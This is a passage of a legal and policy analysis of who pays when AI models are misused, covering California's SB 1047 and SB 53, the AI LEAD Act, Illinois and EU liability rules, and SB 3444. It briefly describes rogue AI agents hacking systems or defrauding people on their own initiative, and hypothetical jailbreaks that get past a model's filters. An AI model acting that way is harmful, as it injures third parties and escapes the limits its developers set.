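Wiener was right. Suppose an officer certified that a model could not help design a nerve agent, and a criminal later used it to do so. If the officer had believed the tests, they would not have committed perjury. If they had hidden a test in which the model succeeded, they might have, but the crime would be lying about the test, not failing to anticipate the misuse.

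Andreessen Horowitz accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury but argued that officers would have to make difficult judgements about which risks to mention and how serious they were. Afraid of prosecution, they would list every danger their lawyers could think of, which would make the certificates less useful. This seems plausible, since companies often respond to disclosure rules this way. Anthropic also asked legislators to remove the word "perjury", which it considered unnecessary.

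In August, legislators removed the penalty of perjury from the bill, but the final version still required a signed statement of compliance. Claims that the risk of prison was a reason for the veto are based on an earlier version.

### Open models and the shutdown rule

Critics also said the bill would effectively ban open-weight models by requiring a "kill switch". A developer cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's computer, so requiring this would have made publishing a large model impossible. Wiener replied that developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled. He repeated this to Lofgren in August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

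Andreessen Horowitz checked Wiener's claim against the July text and found that the exemption for models outside the developer's control covered only "derivatives", not the original model. The firm was right about the wording, but the gap probably mattered little. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy that someone had downloaded would have been exempt unless the developer controlled it. The August amendments extended the exemption to the original model, and the final version clearly supports Wiener.

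But his reply did not answer the objection about liability. Even without a shutdown duty, an open-weight developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies beyond its control did not enable a critical harm. The business groups concluded that this risk would stop companies from publishing large models. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that the bill's opponents included Google and Meta, then the leading American publisher of open-weight models.

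How serious this is depends on the test results. If experts try to make a model give weapons advice before its release and fail, its developer has good evidence of reasonable care. If they succeed within a few hours, the bill would probably have prohibited publishing the model, which supporters would say was the bill's purpose. Many developers would have been between these cases, because their tests would have found some danger and there was no agreed standard for how much was acceptable.

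### OpenAI wanted federal rules

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. It wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them, and that both state and federal government would be weaker if states competed for the few available specialists (OpenAI, 2024). It also warned that differing state laws would slow innovation, drive engineers out of California and weaken the country's position against China. The letter did not argue that only misusers should be liable.

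These are arguments about which government should make the rules. A federal law with the same duties and penalties would have answered the national security objection, although OpenAI might have found other reasons to oppose it. OpenAI also supported the bill's aim of ensuring that companies develop and deploy frontier models safely. Its letter opposing SB 1047 therefore does not establish that it rejected all liability for misuse.

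Wiener mainly answered calls for federal action by arguing that Congress rarely acts. He told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, it had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks. He also doubted that companies would leave California, saying the bill would apply to any developer doing business there, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text contained no such rule. The final version did not add one, so courts would probably have had to decide whether the bill covered developers based outside the state.

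### Anthropic wanted more liability for catastrophes

Anthropic was the only large developer to propose a detailed alternative. On 23 July 2024, it told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). It thought AI safety was too new for the state to prescribe methods. Its own safety policy had taken months to write and still proved ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product.

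Anthropic therefore wanted to leave the content of safety plans to companies. The state would step in before harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic wanted developers to share liability if a weak plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, "even if the catastrophe was partly precipitated by a downstream actor".

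Anthropic's position contradicts the argument that only the misuser should pay. It accepted that a laptop manufacturer should not be liable if a terrorist uses one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot realistically prevent this. But it wrote that developers can in principle train AI systems to avoid helping with destruction, so they have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. It saw the bill mostly as a way to clarify and strengthen existing tort law.

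Its proposal still limited liability to catastrophes, with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and a developer with a good safety plan would not have been liable. The proposal would also have removed much of the state's power to correct a bad plan in advance. A developer could have published a weak plan, followed it and faced no penalty until the developer created an imminent danger or a disaster happened.

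Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions in August. They dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and made the quality of a safety plan relevant to whether the company had taken reasonable care. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. They also kept a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model.

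On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It expected the burden on companies like itself to be manageable. Its remaining concerns included the state's power over audits and the attorney general's ability to seek court orders before any harm occurred. The second concern was justified, since the final text did not require harm for such orders.

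Anthropic's letter was more favourable than OpenAI's but did not endorse the bill. Axios describes both Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Musk backed the bill even though his own company, xAI, was building large models and could have become subject to it.

### The veto and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected mainly to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computing power (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He did not adopt the misuse argument or discuss who should pay when someone misuses a model.

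The first reason is somewhat persuasive. The state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum. As training became cheaper, the law might not have covered a dangerous model until legislators acted. But this is an argument for a better threshold, and it is hard to reconcile with the companies' complaint that the bill covered too much.

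His point about high-risk settings is less convincing for catastrophic misuse. A terrorist would probably use a general chatbot, which other people might use for low-risk tasks like correcting essays, rather than a system that a hospital or bank had bought for important decisions. The danger depends on what the model can do and who can use it, so a rule based on the setting could miss it.

Newsom also rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with those who said there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and called for "severe consequences for bad actors", but did not say whether he meant people who misuse models, careless developers or both.

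A year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's much narrower successor to SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill's requirements shortly before it passed. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but they decide what the plan contains. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

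SB 53 still treats misuse as a risk that developers should manage. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Like SB 1047, it excludes information that is already public, according to the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But SB 53 imposes no general duty of reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and no special liability on a developer whose model enables one. It also doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

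Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 1047 would have set the maximum for a first violation at $10 million or more for any newly trained model over the cost threshold. Victims of a catastrophe would have to rely on ordinary tort law, which would also have been their main recourse under SB 1047.

The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 even though liability for catastrophes had been removed, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended further. The committee warned, however, that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. The trade groups' opposition suggests that liability for misuse had been only part of their objection to SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, although the bill lacked the shared liability for catastrophes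 that the company had called the core of its proposal in 2024.

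## How have developers responded to product-liability and strict-liability bills?

Most of the public opposition to product-liability and strict-liability bills has come from trade groups. Developers' positions on these bills are much harder to find than their positions on SB 1047, even though most of these bills would give victims a new right to sue, which SB 1047 did not. None of the American proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, while the European Union has adopted a directive on defective products that covers software.

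### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced in September by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would make AI systems products under federal law. That would settle an open question in the ChatGPT lawsuits. A victim could win by proving that the developer was careless in designing the system or warning about its dangers, or that the system failed to meet a specific promise the developer had made about it. The developer would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

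That last rule would help the patients in the hospital example, because they would not have to show that the developer was careless about the jailbreak. They would still have to prove that the model was defective when the developer distributed it, and that the defect was a "proximate cause" of their injuries, meaning one closely enough connected to them. The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of misuse, or that the attacker's crime broke the causal chain, but showing that someone had misused the model would not be enough to win.

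It is less clear how the patients would prove a defect. A victim who alleges careless design must normally identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. The bill applies that requirement only to negligence claims, so courts would have to decide what makes a model defective under the strict rule. If they required the same proof, strict liability would add little to negligence. If they treated every successful jailbreak as a defect, developers would pay for nearly all serious misuse of their models, because no developer can yet block every jailbreak.

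The parties could also dispute the date of distribution. An open-weight model has a clear release date, but a developer may update a hosted chatbot every few weeks. The patients would say that the developer distributes the chatbot again each time someone uses it, so a jailbreak that became public last month counts. The developer would prefer the date of the original release.

The bill covers financial losses, damage to reputation and serious emotional distress as well as physical injury, so someone who lost their savings to an AI-assisted fraud would have a better claim than they have now in many states.

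Open-weight developers would get a narrow exemption from strict liability. It applies only if a "substantial modification" was the sole cause of the harm, and a change does not count if the developer authorised it or should reasonably have anticipated it. Developers know that people strip safeguards from published models. In 2024, Meta advised other developers to assume that bad actors might obtain their models, and a victim's lawyer would probably quote that advice to argue that the developer should have anticipated the change.

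The bill would give some protection to deployers, the businesses that use other companies' models. If a deployer asked to be dismissed from a case, the court would have to agree, provided that the developer was also a defendant and could pay, and that the deployer had not substantially altered or deliberately misused the system. But a deployer could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. A startup that built its product on a Chinese open-weight model would therefore be taking a real risk. To reduce that risk, the bill would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits, though this would help little if the developer had no American assets.

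Two other provisions conflict with what companies have wanted. One would bar developers from using their terms of service to limit liability unreasonably, which would probably make a clause like OpenAI's $100 cap unenforceable. The other would let states pass stronger protections, whereas OpenAI had asked the White House six months earlier to override state rules on frontier model security.

Google said in March 2025 that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users, which is hard to reconcile with the foreseeable-misuse rule in Durbin and Hawley's bill. But Google made the statement before the bill existed, so it is evidence of the company's general view, not a response to the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* includes praise from advocates for plaintiffs at the American Association for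 Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center. Lawyers in both groups could earn fees from the suits the bill would allow, although that does not make their arguments wrong.

The sponsors' one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, cites as an advantage that the bill doesn't prescribe the steps a company must take. Critics such as Ball would call this the main problem, because it leaves juries to set the standard.

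Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, which had recorded no votes on the bill by August. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's broad March 2026 draft takes a similar approach and would also repeal Section 230. It would make developers and deployers liable for failing to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The law firm warns that the draft would leave considerable room for state law despite its promise of one national rulebook.

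### Illinois

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes product-liability bills in Illinois, New York and other states, some of which would make developers and deployers jointly liable. Illinois has two bills with the same operative text, both introduced on 5 February 2026. Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored SB 3590, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, and Senator Rachel Ventura sponsored SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*.

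Neither Illinois bill would impose strict liability, so a victim would have to prove carelessness. The bills list careless design, inadequate warnings and a broken promise about the product, and join them with "and". Read literally, they would require a victim to prove all three, which would be difficult. The AI LEAD Act joins a similar list with "or", which is almost certainly what the Illinois sponsors meant.

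A second apparent mistake concerns misuse. In a design case, the victim must prove that the developer "accounted for" both intended uses and reasonably foreseeable unintended ones. The sponsors presumably meant that the victim must prove the developer failed to account for these uses. Legislators could fix both mistakes with a few words, but until they do, a defendant would have strong arguments based on the text.

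With those corrections, the bills would be fairly moderate. The victim would have to show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and that it could have used a practical alternative design. That design could not significantly impair the product's usefulness to its legitimate users. This condition partly answers Andrew Ng's worry about motors too small to be useful, because a victim could not win by proposing a model that refuses every question about chemistry. In the hospital example, the patients could propose the same model with the known jailbreak closed.

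A deployer becomes liable "as a developer" in Illinois if it makes a material and substantial change to the product. It also becomes liable if it intentionally misuses the product contrary to the developer's express warranty and that misuse is a proximate cause of the harm. Licensing or using a model does not by itself make a deployer liable as a developer.

Suppose a company with 300 employees runs a health app with 50,000 users. It licenses a model that the developer has said is suitable for booking appointments but not for giving medical advice.

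- If the company retrains the model to recommend drug doses, it has probably made a substantial change. A patient who takes a dangerous dose could sue it as though it had developed the model.
- If it leaves the model unchanged but tells users to ask it about doses, it may have misused the product. The patient would have to persuade the court that the developer's statement about medical advice was part of a warranty.
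- If it uses the model only for appointments and the model volunteers a dangerous dose, the company isn't liable under these rules just because it licensed the model. The patient would have to sue the developer.

The patient would still need to prove carelessness and the other elements of the claim to hold a company "liable as a developer." If both companies were at fault, the deployer would owe damages reduced by the developer's share of the responsibility. If losses were $10 million and the developer were 70% responsible, for example, the deployer would owe $3 million.

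The rule gives a developer a reason to state narrow intended uses, since a deployer that went beyond them would take on more of the liability. But under the bills, a use the developer intended is not misuse. If the developer specifies no intended use, a court would infer one from how it marketed and distributed the product. A company that advertises its model as an assistant for everything would have trouble arguing that a customer misused it.

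None of this has much to do with the criminals in the misuse debate. The Illinois definition of a deployer excludes individuals, as well as businesses with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users, so a lone hacker would not be a deployer and would remain liable under ordinary law. The federal bill's definition, by contrast, includes anyone who uses an AI system for their own purposes, so the hospital attacker would be a deployer who had deliberately misused the model. That would hardly help the patients, who could already sue the attacker but still could not collect.

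The Illinois bills also offer companies some protection. A court would presume that a product was not defective if the deployer had tested and audited it in line with industry practice, disclosed foreseeable risks and kept records of its training data and safety tests. A victim could rebut this presumption, so it is weaker than a safe harbour. The text gives the benefit to "that deployer", even though the developer would have most of the records. OpenAI might qualify when it runs ChatGPT itself, but perhaps not when it only licenses a model to another company.

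The last confirmed step for both bills was their introduction in February 2026, and neither appears to have become law.

### Maryland's witness list

Maryland's HB 712 shows how companies can oppose a liability bill through trade groups without appearing under their own names. A House of Delegates committee heard the bill on 25 February 2026. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists no AI developers, but the opponents it lists include the Maryland Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group whose members have included Google and Meta. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association and the Electronic Transactions Association, which represents payment companies, also opposed the bill.

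Supporters included the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation. Both the Maryland Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Consumer Data Industry Association, whose members include credit bureaus, wanted amendments.

The list doesn't give reasons for the positions it records. Insurers probably disliked the bill because they would have to pay many of the claims and have little data to price them. TechNet's opposition is reasonable evidence of what its largest members would tolerate, but not of what each of them believes. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53 in California while several trade groups opposed it. A developer has to state a different view publicly to get credit for it, and none did at this hearing, which is the bill's last confirmed step.

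### Gabriel Weil's bills in Rhode Island and New York

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, helped legislators in Rhode Island and New York write bills for a different problem, in which an AI system harms a stranger even though its developer and user were both careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's concern that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that under current law "no one could be liable" for it.

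The Rhode Island bill, introduced in 2025, would close this gap by making the developer strictly liable to an injured non-user if the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had a human done it. For example, a user might ask an agent to raise money for a charity, and the agent might defraud pensioners to do it. A human fundraiser who did this would be liable, so the developer would be too, even if it had tested the agent thoroughly.

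This strict-liability rule is meant for harm that the user neither intended nor had reason to expect. If the user had told the agent to defraud pensioners, the victims would sue the user, and would have to rely on ordinary negligence law against the developer. Because the bill mostly leaves deliberate crimes to existing law, it is consistent with much of the industry's argument about misuse, even though the industry might call it extreme.

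Comparing the model with a human also answers Ramakrishnan's objection to a general rule of strict liability. If a model teaches programming well to a student who later steals cryptocurrency, it has done nothing that would make a human teacher liable. The hardest cases would be those where the user's intentions were mixed or unclear. Soelberg, for example, killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. He intended to kill her when he did it, but perhaps not when the conversations began.

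Weil has separately proposed using punitive damages to deter catastrophes, but these bills do not depend on that idea. Neither state appears to have passed such a bill.

### Europe

The European Union began with two proposals. In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Liability Directive together with a revision of the EU's 1985 directive on defective products. (A directive sets rules that each member state must write into its own law.)

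The AI Liability Directive would still have required victims to prove fault, unlike a strict-liability law, but it would have made the rest of their case easier. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the victim proved that the company had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output, and the company could then have tried to disprove the connection. The presumption would have helped victims who could show that a company skipped a required safety test but could not trace how that affected a particular answer from the model.

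In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, and it did so later that year. Its official reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the EU's institutions. Technology trade groups had argued that the directive was unnecessary alongside the new product rules and the EU's AI Act. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the aim was to reduce bureaucracy and denied that American pressure was the cause.

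Industry lobbying probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because member states had made little progress on the text and the Commission was cutting regulation in many areas at the time. The public opposition came mainly from trade groups, so it is weak evidence of any one developer's view.

The revised Product Liability Directive survived and applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and holds manufacturers strictly liable for defects. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes both directives as signs that European lawmakers saw a gap in the existing rules, particularly because evidence is difficult to obtain.

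A victim must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, considering its reasonably foreseeable use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence.

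The directive is clearer than American law about third parties. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer owes the victim no less. The drafters had in mind hackers who exploit a security flaw. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale while it still controls the product, including defects caused by software updates or the lack of them. If the hospital attack took place in Europe, the patients could argue that the developer had kept control of the model and left a known jailbreak open.

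The patients might also lose because the directive covers software but not information as such. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that instructions for attacking a hospital are also information. The patients would reply that their complaint is about software with faulty safeguards. American plaintiffs make a similar argument to try to avoid Section 230. No court has had the chance to decide this under the new directive.

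The directive also allows only people, not companies, to claim, and it excludes purely financial losses, so most fraud victims would get nothing. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a volunteer who publishes a model, but it may not protect a large company that releases one to attract customers to its other services. As in Illinois, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

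### Washington after the hacking incidents

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and later disclosures of hacking by other AI models, made liability more attractive to some people who opposed new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, also preferred existing liability law to new rules.

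Their position is hard to reconcile with the White House's March 2026 recommendation that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Most existing liability law is state law, which would no longer apply to misuse cases if Congress followed the recommendation. The two positions are compatible only if Bessent meant that developers should pay for what their models do on their own, not for what criminals do with them. He did not draw that distinction in the remark Stanciuc quotes. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm.

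In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" bill for the most advanced AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

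The government would apparently enforce this duty of care, whereas injured people enforce the one in negligence law by suing. A bill like this could therefore require developers to guard against misuse without giving injured people a new claim. It would also override state AI laws. Victims could end up worse off than before if that included ordinary tort law, but their suits could continue if it covered only AI statutes such as SB 53. The senators had not published a text when the talks became public, so it was unknown which state laws the bill would override.

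On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee led by Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he wanted to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He said that if a product crashes a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He also wanted criminal penalties for hacking to apply to companies and users. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the senators' effort as bipartisan, and Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) names the Democrat Chris Murphy as Hawley's partner on the bill.

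Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. If the bill required recklessness, victims would find many cases easier to bring under existing negligence law, as long as the bill left that law in place. Stanciuc describes a lower standard, close to negligence, under which developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that state tort law was flexible enough to cover new situations, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability anyway. He noted that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

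Hawley said he had invited Sam Altman, who declined to attend. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the invitation had come only the previous Friday and that the company wanted to work with Hawley and others on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". The spokesperson took no position on liability in the statement Roll Call published, so OpenAI could support Hawley's bill, oppose it or hope for a safety law that does not address liability.

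The day before, AI executives had met President Trump at the White House and signed commitments stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and listing controls and audits that companies should adopt. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". A victim could perhaps cite them as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable, but they gave nobody a right to compensation. Several Republicans at the hearing, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, put more emphasis on competing with China.

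On 7 October, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, which makes this a strict-liability proposal like Weil's. Its focus on agents fits the Hugging Face break-in better than Tumbler Ridge, where the alleged help came from a chatbot's answers. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

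The **Stop Rogue AI Act**, another 2026 proposal, would base liability on practical control over a system. Forkast reports that developers could not easily shift responsibility to users if the design or safety settings of their systems had contributed to the harm. Google had also told the White House that responsibility should follow control, but it wanted an exemption for misuse. This proposal has no such general exemption. Its supporters have cited a campus shooting and the Hugging Face break-in.

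A law written for rogue agents might not cover misuse. Suppose Congress made developers liable only for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a user asks an agent to test a company's security and it breaks into a different company's systems, the developer would presumably be liable. If the user tells it to attack that second company, the developer could argue that the rule does not apply because the model did what the user intended. Legislators would need to specify whose intention counts, because a developer that trained its model to refuse such requests did not intend the attack either.

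## Have developers asked for protection from liability?

At least one major developer, OpenAI, has asked for protection from liability. It requested "liability protections" from the White House in March 2025. In April 2026 it testified for an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes, but a month later it disowned that part of the bill. Anthropic opposed the bill. Google said in 2025 that developers should not bear responsibility for misuse, a position that would also protect them from liability if a legislature made it law.

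Asking for a liability shield goes further than opposing a new liability law, because a shield takes away claims that people already have. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left Californians' existing claims intact. In the hospital example, if legislators reject a strict-liability bill, the patients can still sue the developer for ignoring a known jailbreak, but a shield that covered the attack could end that suit. A company can consistently oppose strict liability and still accept that it should pay for harm caused by its own carelessness.

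The term "safe harbour" can also mean protection from regulation. In August 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom that developers who follow federal and international safety frameworks should have a safe harbour from California's own rules, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay by nomadsvagabonds that criticises the letter. That would have spared OpenAI from complying with several overlapping regimes, but it would not have stopped an injured person from suing. SB 3444 combined a similar idea about overlapping frameworks with immunity from liability.

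### What SB 3444 would have done

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on 4 February 2026. The bill covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. This definition is wider than the one in SB 1047, which required a model to meet both criteria. SB 3444 would have shielded only developers from liability. A hospital or startup that deployed the same model would have remained liable under ordinary law, and victims who could not sue the developer would have had more reason to sue the deployer.

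The shield applies to "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways.

The first is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Misuse would mainly fall under this one, since it would normally cover a terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen.

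The second is conduct by a model with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human did it. An obvious example is an agent that breaks into a bank on its own initiative. But the bill also counts conduct that would be soliciting or aiding a crime, which might cover more ordinary misuse. For example, a chatbot might help a user plan a massacre, and a human who gave the same answers might be guilty of aiding it. The developer could argue that the chatbot wrote the answers without human intervention, and the victims would reply that a human asked for them.

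Most current lawsuits would fall outside the bill. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed or wounded 35 people, well below the threshold. The hospital attack injured 30. A human used the model to attack computers and no listed weapon was involved, so the attack would not qualify even with 3,000 injuries unless the model had acted largely on its own.

A developer would keep the shield only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents. The first is a safety protocol that summarises how the company tests for critical harm, what results would worry it, what safeguards it uses, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it will monitor deployed models. The second is a report, published when the model is released, that summarises the test results and how the company responded. The company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from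 both.

These conditions are weak. The bill sets no minimum for the tests or the safeguards, so each developer writes its own standard. The protocol must explain "whether and how" the developer uses outside testers, so a developer could comply by writing that it uses none. The developer must have followed its protocol before releasing the model, but the bill does not make the shield depend on following it afterwards. A developer that promised to watch for abuse and then cut its monitoring team might still qualify, unless a court found the cuts reckless. A developer can skip both documents if it reasonably expects that the new model will not differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it has already evaluated.

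The bill also offers two alternatives to a developer that has a similar protocol. The developer can agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Or it can sign an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for testing and lets the government publish information about models already on the market. Neither alternative requires the model to pass a test. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also count as complying with the Illinois bill.

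OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the EU's code in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to federal testing in 2024. California's SB 53 already required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports. The leading companies could therefore probably have obtained immunity in Illinois by doing what they had already promised to do or what California already required.

### A careless developer and a chemical weapon

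Suppose a developer's protocol commits it to testing whether its new model can help with chemical weapons. The tests show that it can, so the company adds a filter, but it tests the filter only in English. Other leading developers test their filters in many languages. Nobody at the company suspects a problem. A user writing in Portuguese gets past the filter, builds a weapon with the model's help and seriously injures 150 people, whose losses average $2 million.

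Under ordinary negligence law, the victims have a good case. They can argue that a reasonable developer would have tested other languages and that the company knew people might try to make weapons. They would still have to prove that the user could not have built the weapon without the model. If they succeeded, the developer would owe up to $300 million.

Under SB 3444, the victims would get nothing from the developer. More than 100 people suffered serious injuries from a chemical weapon, and the developer published its protocol, followed it and published its report. The developer was careless, but probably not reckless, because it did not know that the filter failed in Portuguese. The user would still be liable, but is probably in prison and unable to pay.

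The result might change if managers had released the model after an engineer warned them about the other languages, because a jury could call that reckless. But the victims would need to learn about the warning, probably from the company's internal messages, and the developer would try to have the case dismissed before it had to hand those over. A company might also decide to investigate less, although a court can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness.

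Because of the threshold, a developer could owe more for a smaller attack. If the weapon had injured 99 people instead of 150, the harm would not be "critical" and the developer could owe up to $198 million, but it would owe nothing for the larger attack. Near the threshold, the developer's lawyers would have a reason to argue that more people had been badly hurt, and the victims' lawyers to argue that some of the injuries were minor.

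In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities don't usually escape liability by showing that they lacked intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil, who worked on the Rhode Island and New York bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. The chemical weapon case supports them. Careful developers already have a defence to negligence claims, so in practice SB 3444 would mainly have protected careless ones, along with any developer facing a strict-liability claim.

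### OpenAI changes its position

A Senate subcommittee chaired by Cunningham discussed the bill on 9 April. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, describes the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Jarrett Catlin of TechNet warned the senators that smaller companies would struggle to follow different rules in every state. He also asked for "clear incentives for responsible behavior" without one compliance regime for everyone, according to Schweikert (2026) in *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*. A safe harbour would fit that description, but neither Cutinello nor Schweikert reports that he endorsed the one in SB 3444.

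Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told the senators that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. The weapons clause therefore addressed a risk that developers themselves had described.

WIRED reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill, and later that Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told Munis that a transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". His description is slightly too broad, because reckless developers would have remained liable and the bill did not apply to smaller harms.

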